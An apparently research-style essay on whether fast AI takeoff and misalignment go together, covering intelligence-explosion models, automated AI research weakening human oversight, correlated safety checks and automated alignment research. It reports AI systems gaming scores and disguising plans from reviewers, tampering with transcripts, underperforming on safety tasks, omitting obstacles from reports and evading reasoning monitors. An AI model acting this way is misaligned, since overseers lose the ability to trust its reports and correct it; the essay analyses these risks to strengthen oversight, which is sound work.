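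A commenter on his essay defends the link between gradual progress and alignment more directly, arguing that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, alignment methods that work on one should usually work on the next. The commenter cites Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for the main stage of training grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. On that estimate, doubling accuracy would take about a million times as much computing power, so larger training runs alone should bring only gradual gains. The commenter accepts that this argument could fail if AI systems improve themselves.

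Byrnes replies that this leaves out his main concern, an AI that becomes far more capable by learning on its own. In that case, a smooth trend in models that developers improve would be weak evidence about how quickly a system could improve by itself, or whether it would stay aligned.

If Byrnes is right, close human supervision, rather than deep learning as such, makes progress gradual and alignment tractable. Supervision slows progress because people take time to check things, and it helps keep a system aligned. Developers can give up close supervision while keeping gradient descent, human data and direct control of the network.

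### Gradual progress with a misaligned system

Even if gradual progress and tractable alignment are correlated, as optimists claim, gradual progress could still carry a large risk. Suppose supervised and autonomous development are equally likely and both use deep learning. The probabilities are illustrative, and F and M are independent within each row.

| Kind of development | P(F) | P(M) | P(F,M) | P(not F,M) |
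|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Autonomous | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Misalignment is more likely after a fast takeoff (63%) than after a slow one (35%). But slightly more than half of all misaligned systems appear after a slow takeoff, because slow takeoffs are more common.

Misalignment could persist even if progress is gradual. Each generation of models might cheat a little when it predicts it won't be caught. Developers would fix the cases they noticed, and the next generation would learn to cheat in places they did not check. No model would be very different from its predecessor, so there might never be an obvious time to stop development.

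Developers might also have a solution and not use it, and tractable alignment lowers P(M) only if the developers of the most capable systems use the solution. Byrnes points out that some people will want an AI that pursues a goal relentlessly, for example to win a war or make a lot of money, and that others will underestimate the danger or want to see what happens. He also suspects that people would waste any time that a gradual change to autonomous learning gave them.

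The opposite combination, a fast takeoff with an aligned system, is also possible, since good training methods might keep working as research sped up. Belrose does not assume that deep learning guarantees gradual progress. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, she warns that pausing AI development could make a fast takeoff more likely. She also stresses that developers need feedback, in which case gradual progress would directly improve alignment as well as being a sign of better alignment.

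### What a test of the correlation would need

Past progress cannot show whether gradual improvement and alignment go together, because Epoch's index shows only one clear change of pace since 2023, which is too few to estimate a correlation. Researchers could get more data by comparing many pairs of successive models from different developers, recording how much capability rose and how much misaligned behaviour changed on a fixed set of tests. They would need to use the same judges throughout and control for how much each developer spent on safety, since a developer in a hurry might make larger jumps and do less alignment work.

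*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* partly shows how to make the measurements. It compares each harmful kind of fine-tuning with a matched harmless one and reports capability and coherence separately from eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. Without such checks, a model that has only become confused could count as misaligned.

An experiment could separate the possible causes better. Researchers would train several series of models to the same final level of ability, some in small steps and others in large ones, and some under close supervision and others learning mostly alone. Every series would need the same number of correction cycles. Otherwise, the models trained in small steps might be better aligned only because developers had more chances to repair them. The two mixed conditions would be the most informative:

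| What keeps models aligned | Large steps, close supervision | Small steps, learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning itself | Alignment holds | Alignment holds |
| Gradual change | Alignment often fails | Alignment holds |
| Supervision | Alignment holds | Alignment often fails |

The result would matter for policy. If gradual change itself keeps models aligned, a rule that limits the size of each step should reduce the risk even if people do little checking between steps. If supervision keeps them aligned, the rule helps only to the extent that people use the extra time to examine what their systems have learned.

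## Automated AI research as a cause of both speed and weaker human oversight

If close human supervision both slows AI progress and helps keep systems aligned, a developer that hands AI research over to AI may lose both effects. It gains an enormous research workforce, which could cause a fast takeoff (F). It also can no longer see much of what that workforce does, so misalignment (M) is more likely to go uncorrected. This link between F and M depends on a decision that developers can make differently, whereas a sharp left turn would link them through a fact about machine intelligence.

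### The feedback loop

AI can improve through better chips or better software, which includes training methods, data, code and cheaper ways of running a model. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a developer can use it almost at once, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. When AI systems do research that used to need people, the effective research workforce grows. That workforce then makes AI more capable or cheaper to run, which enlarges the workforce again.

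The initial growth alone could be huge. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (units of text, usually words or parts of words) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours, which they count as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ.

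This estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher needs no more computing power to run than present systems. Running that workforce would also take all the computing power OpenAI has for running models, including what it uses to serve customers. But even a workforce a hundred times smaller would far outnumber the company's human researchers.

### The returns parameter

Progress can slow down even as the number of AI researchers grows, because ideas get harder to find. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives the example of a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled the efficiency of AI, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need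 four and a half months.

Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and if the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. Progress speeds up as long as each doubling needs fewer than twice as many papers as the one before.

The returns parameter, r, expresses this as a single number. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort that has ever gone into it. One doubling of software therefore takes 1/r doublings of total effort, and each takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, the workforce has also doubled in the meantime, so

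time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last one

At r = 1 the doubling time stays constant and growth is exponential. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and at r = 3 each takes 37% less time.

If r stays above 1, the doubling times add up to a finite total, and the model predicts infinite progress within a fixed time, eight months in the example with three papers. Hardly anyone takes this literally. Ord shows that infinite progress would require the generation time, the time to go once round the feedback loop, to fall rapidly towards zero, but training and testing a new system will always take some time. Growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time, so his result doesn't rule out a fast takeoff.

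A fast takeoff is also possible with r below 1 if the first doublings come quickly enough. Eth and Davidson consider an r of 0.9 with a first doubling in three days. Progress slows from the start, but software still doubles 30 times in the first year, which is about five years' progress at the pace they take as current. Roughly half of those doublings come in the first three months, which is years of progress in months, as F requires. Three days is an extreme assumption, and elsewhere they assume a month.

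### Estimates of r

Nobody can measure r for fully automated research before it exists, so researchers estimate it from the past. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort of human researchers has grown. Eth and Davidson collect estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
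| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's five fields, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They warn against relying on the last row, which divides a 28% annual gain in efficiency by 7% annual growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. They then adjust the estimates upwards, because these studies leave out much of the progress from improving models after their main training and giving them new abilities. Their best guess is that r is between about 1 and 4, with high uncertainty.

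Chan and colleagues use later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, which favours acceleration. But only one of the three 90% ranges lies entirely above 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.7, so the evidence is also compatible with progress that fades.

To find out how quickly progress would accelerate, Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

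dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

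The average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does at the present pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, the progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This result depends on λ as well as on r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord notes that models of this kind normally keep λ at 1 or below, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If r stays at about 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with λ at 1 and about 44 months with λ at 0.5.

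The calculation could also overestimate the time needed, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when millions of AI researchers join the work. If their arrival cut the first doubling to one month, as Eth and Davidson suppose for illustration, progress would reach ten times today's pace in less than three months under the original values of λ and β. The estimate of a year and a half is therefore one of a wide range of possible results.

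### What could hold the loop back

Past estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some of the software progress in those years may have come from the larger experiments this allowed, in which case r would be lower with a fixed stock of hardware. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone can't drive an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, so automated researchers might learn a good deal from small experiments.

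Training time also slows progress, since the largest runs can take three months or more. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, but nobody knows how much they can improve a model this way.

As AI does more of the other work, human checking takes up a growing share of the time. Human checking is already the constraint on code at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The article describes this as a case of Amdahl's law, by which the slow steps in a process limit its overall speed, as they do in a correction cycle. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, including 10 days of human review, and AI does everything else fifty times faster. The cycle then takes 11.8 days, making research about 8.5 times as fast as before. If the developer drops the review, the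 cycle takes 1.8 days and research is about 56 times as fast as before.

As AI improves, developers therefore gain more speed by dropping the review. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a professor who expects people to become the bottleneck once AI can run whole research cycles, and who predicts that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". If he is right, the developers that progress fastest will tend to be those that check least, and F and M will occur together even if speed itself does not cause misalignment.

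### How much output people could oversee

Developers might weaken oversight without deciding to, because automated researchers produce so much. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates the volume by supposing that 10,000 AI agents each generate 1,000 tokens a second, which comes to about 10¹² tokens a day in total. A thousand people who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week read about 10⁸ words a day, so the agents produce about 10,000 times as much as the people can read. If the number of agents grows in line with the world's AI computing power, the ratio reaches about a million after four years.

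The exact inputs matter little. At 100 tokens a second, the agents would still produce a thousand times too much, and Lermen's total is only a tenth of what Chan and colleagues think OpenAI could generate.

The assumption that people need to read everything is much more doubtful. A research director does not follow every thought of every employee, and most of an agent's tokens are intermediate reasoning, failed attempts and routine code. Using Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens for a day's research, Lermen's agents would do two million researcher-days of work every day, or 2,000 for each of the thousand human readers. A one-page summary of 500 words for each researcher-day would add up to a billion words, ten times what the readers could manage. Even one page per researcher per week would be slightly too much. Reading only summaries would therefore greatly reduce the problem without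 eliminating it, and someone or something would have to write those summaries honestly.

Random spot checks would catch bad habits much more reliably than rare sabotage. Suppose the agents produce a billion passages of a thousand words each day, and people read 100,000 of them chosen at random. Readers would see a fault that appears in one passage in a thousand about 100 times a day. A fault that appears in one passage in a million would occur a thousand times a day, but readers would see it only about once every ten days, and they would still have to recognise it.

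Developers could also use AI systems to monitor other AI systems and pass suspicious cases to people. The monitors could check all of the output, but people would need a reason to trust them. Many such schemes rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Lermen cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in which the model mentioned being under evaluation in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29%. Someone who read every transcript in full would have missed most of these cases. Lermen adds that an automated researcher looking for efficiency might build successors that reason in a form people cannot read.

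People may also stop checking the automated research. Lermen notes that, in other kinds of automation, people check less once the first few rounds of output have turned out well. This could happen even at a developer with enough reviewers and good intentions.

On the other hand, automated research can leave a much fuller record than human research, because investigators can search an agent's logs after something goes wrong but can't search a human team's past thoughts. The logs help only if they are intact and the failure was survivable. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their transcripts.

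Together, these points make Lermen's ratio a poor measure of how much oversight people would lose. People could probably still notice widespread faults, but they would have much more trouble noticing rare or deliberately hidden ones, which matter most for M.

### How weaker oversight could raise misalignment

Weak oversight can leave faults in an AI system and let them pass to its successors. A misaligned model has little influence on the next one when people build each model. But Ord points out that if AI does the building, a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt every later one. Anthropic has described a less deliberate version in which rare cases of misalignment compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them" (quoted in The Decoder).

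Suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a lasting hidden fault, and all later generations inherit it. After ten generations, the newest system has about a 40% chance of being misaligned. If people catch and remove four out of five such faults, the chance of a lasting fault falls to 1% per generation, and the chance of misalignment after ten generations falls to just under 10%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a modest lapse in checking could add up over successive generations. Automated research may also produce more generations each year, and after twenty unchecked generations the chance of misalignment is 64%.

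A successor trained on different data might not inherit its predecessor's fault, and AI systems might find faults that people miss. People in the example also stay equally good at checking, whereas Chan and colleagues expect them to get worse at it as they stop doing research themselves.

### How much research AI does now

AI systems already do much of the engineering in AI development. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single-digit percentages in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research, where the evidence of automation is weaker.

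By a broader measure, which covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, the share of work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, according to its September 2026 post on these measurements, so the figures depend on an AI's judgement of how much AI contributed. A consistent bias in that judgement could distort the monthly figures more than the increase between them.

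In an outside review, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February case about the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the case relied on a staff survey whose size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall level of risk.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements, and people still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Chan and colleagues write that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete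 in hours or days.

An independent test points to a similar gap between engineering and research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and newer models have appeared since.

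None of this yet amounts to a self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues, citing *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Tom Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), write that productivity gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. Epoch's capabilities index has also kept rising at about 15 points a year. This steady rate is only weak evidence against a coming acceleration, because most of the increase in Anthropic's 26% figure happened within five months, and new research methods take time to show up in finished models.

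*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes observers who interpret the same facts differently. Some see the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see something closer to the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

Field and colleagues found a similar split when they interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample may lean towards people who already took the subject seriously, since 182 researchers received an invitation and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews also predate nearly all of the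 automation that Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported.

Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear view expected developers to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, citing competitive advantage and limited computing power. If developers did this, outsiders would lose track of the work at about the same time as the developers' own staff did.

### A common cause that developers can control

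Automation affects F and M through two decisions that developers can partly separate: how much research to give to AI, and how much of it people check. A developer could use AI to speed up research and still require human approval at the points that matter most, such as before a new model starts training or takes over research from its predecessor. In the example with the 100-day cycle, if the developer cut the review from ten days to one by concentrating on these points, research would be about 36 times as fast as before, though about a third slower than with no review.

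Automating AI research could also let people spend more time on oversight as AI takes over their other work. Eth and Davidson observe that if AI did 95% of research tasks, human researchers could put twenty times as much effort into the remaining 5%. Those tasks could include reviewing the decisions that shape a successor AI's goals.

Suppose that, with unchecked automation, the probability of a fast takeoff is 0.5 and the probability of misalignment given a fast takeoff is 0.7, so the probability of both is 0.35. If good oversight lowers the probability of misalignment given a fast takeoff to 0.4 without slowing anything down, the probability of both falls to 0.20. If oversight also lowers the probability of a fast takeoff to 0.3, because review takes time, the probability of both falls to 0.12. Oversight would make misalignment less likely in a slow takeoff too, so this reduction does not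 simply move risk from fast takeoffs to slow ones.

A forecaster who knew that oversight had held up throughout a fast takeoff should worry less about misalignment than one who knew only that the takeoff was fast, because the speed would no longer be a sign that people had stopped checking. Some of the link between F and M would remain, since a fast takeoff still leaves fewer rounds of correction.

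Competition makes automated AI research, the common cause of speed and weaker oversight, harder to control, because a developer that keeps its human reviewers may fall behind one that doesn't. According to The Next Web, Anthropic similarly argues that a pause by one company alone would mostly change who leads, and it proposes a verifiable arrangement among several developers in several countries.

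Any such arrangement needs information that companies now keep internal. Chan and colleagues propose that developers report how much of their research AI produces, how fast their algorithms are improving and how people oversee the work, and that auditors work inside some companies to check. They also suggest limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether regulators should set fixed "red lines", but almost all favoured measures to increase transparency.

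Developers and regulators would have to act before AI research is fully automated. METR's review criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that this research could accelerate substantially while people still do some of it. A rule that applied only once AI could do all of this work might take effect after the work had sped up and people had stopped checking most of it.

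## Whether automated alignment research can keep up

AI systems that help build more capable successors could also help align them. If automation sped up both kinds of work by the same factor, a fast takeoff (F) would give developers as many correction cycles as a slow one, and one of the main reasons to expect misalignment (M) in a fast takeoff would disappear. Whether that happens depends on how much alignment research AI can do well, and on whether people can detect flaws in that research.

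### Each generation helping to align the next

The hopeful plan starts with a system, Agent 0, that can run useful alignment experiments. Developers first satisfy themselves that it is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Agent 0 and human researchers then develop ways to align Agent 1, which is slightly more capable, and gather evidence on whether they have succeeded. If the evidence is good enough, Agent 1 helps align Agent 2, and people hand over more of the research at each step. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe this plan to criticise it. The plan relies on the gap between successive agents staying small enough that each can do the research needed to align the next.

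There is a strong case for trying to automate alignment research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith argues that people only need to build an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He thinks this is no harder than aligning a superintelligence and probably much easier, and many fast copies of that AI could then help with the rest. He used to judge the difficulty of alignment by asking whether people alone could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, but he now thinks that was the wrong question. He most fears a situation in which AI does the capabilities research while alignment still depends on a few slow humans.

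### Failure without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues examine a case in which no agent is scheming and people review the work, but the research still produces a convincing safety assessment that is wrong. Developers then deploy a misaligned system, believing it is safe. The plan could also fail because an agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a method that works and developers know it, but Bowkis and colleagues set those possibilities aside.

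Their argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. A fuzzy task has no such test, and competent experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed without good evidence that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether.

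Progress in capabilities research is mostly easy to measure, because a developer can train a model, score it on a benchmark and try again. Alignment researchers cannot safely test what a system would do if it could cause serious harm, so they use proxies, such as honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. Someone must then judge how strongly good results on these proxies suggest that a more capable system is safe, and this judgement is fuzzy and hard to supervise.

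Physicists gave up the aether after later experiments and theory exposed the mistake, but an error in a safety assessment may come to light only when the AI system does something catastrophic.

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to catch than those of human researchers, whose colleagues also miss some. One reason is that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's research reports contain 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training then removes those same percentages, the next batch of reports has 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones. Reviewers now catch 9 errors instead of 50, so the agent seems to have improved by over 80%, but the number they miss has fallen only from 50 to 41.

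That example assumes training only removes errors, but training might also teach an agent to hide them. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) report that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Later, an agent might defend a new alignment method with arguments that people cannot follow.

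Claims about how much worse agents' errors would be than people's still rest largely on argument. Bowkis and colleagues point to false proofs and exaggerated claims in the work of present models, but acknowledge that many such errors are fairly easy to catch. However, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a November 2026 review of OpenAI's safety documentation, quotes the company's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

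### Evidence that fails together

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, together they make scheming look very unlikely. But if all ten assume the same false theory of what drives an agent's behaviour, they could all be misleading.

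Human researchers also share blind spots, because people in one field share methods and biases, but automation makes this problem worse. A hundred researchers from different universities have partly different blind spots, whereas a hundred copies of one model have the same weights, so if one copy overlooks a flaw, the others probably will too. Adding AI reviewers may not help much if they resemble the AI researchers. Yet people may have little choice but to rely on them. Christiano predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for humans to follow, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

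### Worked example 3: five checks with one shared flaw

A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is misaligned, and runs five checks on it. Each check misses a misaligned model 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The model passes all five. (The numbers are illustrative.)

If the checks are independent, the probability that all five miss a misaligned model is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. A model that passes all five then has a 0.008% probability of being misaligned, about one in 12,500.

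Now suppose all five checks assume that the model cannot tell a test from real use. This assumption has a 10% chance of being false, in which case a misaligned model behaves well in every check. If it is true, each check independently misses a misaligned model about 11% of the time, so each check's overall miss rate is still 20%. The probability that all five miss is then just over 10%, and the probability of misalignment after five passes is 2.4%, about 300 times as high as if the checks were fully independent.

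| Evidence so far | P(M) if checks are independent | P(M) if checks share the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Five passes | 0.008% | 2.4% |
| Fifty passes | almost zero | 2.4% |
| Five passes, plus one from a check without the flaw | 0.002% | 0.5% |

A developer who validated the checks one at a time would miss the flaw, because each check performs equally well whether or not it shares it. Running 45 more checks of the same kind would barely reduce the remaining risk, but adding one that did not rely on the same assumption would cut it by about four-fifths.

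The developer could run all five checks on models known to be misaligned to see whether the checks fail together. However, Bowkis and colleagues warn that the correlation between failures can change suddenly. If the newest model is the first that can recognise a test, the checks would have failed separately in every trial and would then fail together on that model, the first for which a joint failure matters.

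This kind of overconfidence also makes a failed response (R) more likely when a system is misaligned. Developers with a lot of evidence that a system is safe will probably restrict it less and take longer to believe that something has gone wrong.

Methods for dealing with correlated evidence are immature. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes map the dependences between pieces of evidence in a network, and Bowkis and colleagues suggest trying this for AI. They also propose having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. In present forms of scalable oversight, people judge difficult work by splitting it into easier parts or by listening to AI systems debate it. Bowkis and colleagues are less satisfied with these methods, which have no good way of combining the parts when the uncertainties are correlated.

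### What automated researchers have achieved

Automated researchers have already made progress on measurable alignment problems. The most extensive test is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August. It covers ten failures with public benchmarks, including deception, jailbreaks, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what people want).

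For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score from a separate evaluator. The agents could see one another's results but not the benchmark questions, and they could not simply copy good behaviour from a stronger model. The evaluator rejected any method that significantly harmed the small model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

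For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved on the original model, including on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea for one of seven of these failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents could see how a method scored and improve it, while the people got one attempt. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflates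 it. The more striking result is that agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

Monitoring flagged cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 logged attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the monitoring, so any kind of cheating it tends to overlook would be missing from the count. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

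Another experiment comes close to the plan of using each generation of models to align the next. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score, while Anthropic's full training of the released model closed 72%.

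The speed is impressive even by the standards of a fast takeoff. The two models were two points apart on Epoch's capabilities index, which is less than two months' progress at the recent rate of about 15 points a year. At ten times that rate, AI would improve by two points in about five days, and a 60-hour search would still finish in that time. But the 65% should be discounted heavily, because it is a score on the same automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, and it covers only the ten chosen failures. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains from these methods survive extensive further training on other tasks, which any system in a takeoff would probably undergo.

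An earlier experiment shows that success on small models may not carry over. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker one as its teacher, much as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. But when Anthropic applied the agents' best method to Claude Sonnet 4 using its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. This trial tested one idea once, so it may understate what the agents could do. Anthropic also deliberately chose a problem with one objective measure of success, and says most alignment problems are less tidy.

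### Why alignment may still improve more slowly

Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Their agents could test hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour of training. But some failures may appear only after a system has worked for days. Running one trial at a time, an agent can finish 96 half-hour trials in 48 hours, but 96 week-long trials would take almost two years, or a week with 96 times as much hardware.

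Capabilities researchers face a similar delay if they want to know whether a system can do a week's work. But they can usually learn something from every trial, whereas alignment researchers may be looking for dangerous misbehaviour that rarely occurs. If it occurs in one week-long run in a thousand, they need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Agents cannot improve benchmark scores for some failures because no benchmark exists, either because the failures are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Even with benchmarks, the agents needed several for each failure, because the improvement did not generalise when Chen and colleagues let them optimise only one. Automation could therefore leave people with the difficult work of deciding what to measure. Capabilities research has a head start here too. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*,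 frmsaul (2026) observes that benchmarks exist for automating capabilities research but that safety research has no large equivalent.

An agent may also put less work into alignment than into capabilities. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did this on some tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news article, researchers made pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation. Astra met 16% of the hidden requirements when a task looked like capabilities research and 10% when it looked like safety research. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

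OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, though it could not exclude motives missing from Astra's written reasoning. The simplest explanation is excessive caution, because the gap grew by half when researchers told Astra to be careful. The effect can slow alignment research even without bad intent. One researcher using Astra to study sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after switching to another model. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most such sessions as misaligned behaviour, according to *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Developers can probably correct a bias like this once they know about it, and in one experiment OpenAI eliminated the gap by reversing the effect of a particular set of training data.

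### Judging the work and judging the worker

Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, even though some of it will be hard to evaluate. He distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To decide whether to trust a physics textbook, for example, a reader can check its claims or look into who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it. In practice, most evaluation combines the two. An employer, for instance, may be able to catch a programmer's honest mistakes but not bugs he hid on purpose. If she has good evidence that he is honest, ordinary checks may be enough.

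Evaluating an AI's outputs includes human review and scalable oversight. Carlsmith suspects that these methods have a limit, since a crowd of untrained workers probably couldn't assess new research in string theory however many AI debates they heard. Evaluating the process means finding out how a system behaves where people cannot check its answers. Researchers might train a model on easy physics problems and see whether it also does honest, competent work on medium ones. Success would be some evidence about how it will handle problems too hard for them to grade. They can also examine the model's internal activity for signs of deception.

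He is most optimistic about alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments. Biologists and physicists have made steady progress this way, and alignment researchers also directly control the models they study, can run experiments at computer speed, and often need less computing power than capabilities researchers. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as inventing new alignment strategies or judging a whole safety case, where people can do little except think and argue. Humans have a much weaker record of settling such questions.

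His answer is to automate the experimental part first and use it to improve evaluation of the rest. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields could then try to reproduce those results with the AI's help, using different methods of oversight. Automated researchers could run thousands of such tests to find out which methods let people judge work beyond their own expertise.

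This is a good reply to anyone who thinks automated alignment research is hopeless, but it does not fully answer Bowkis and colleagues. They argue that even apparently crisp experiments involve fuzzy decisions, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results, and that every new agent needs an overall safety assessment. Carlsmith agrees that writing a safety case is partly conceptual. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do most of the conceptual work needed for the first expert-level automated researchers. In a fast takeoff, though, people would have to do that work more often. If they now have to assess a new generation every six months, they would have to assess one about every 18 days at ten times the pace.

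Evaluating the process could reduce this burden, but that requires reliable evidence about what a system is doing. That evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI found that, under adversarial conditions, models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mostly when researchers instructed them to.

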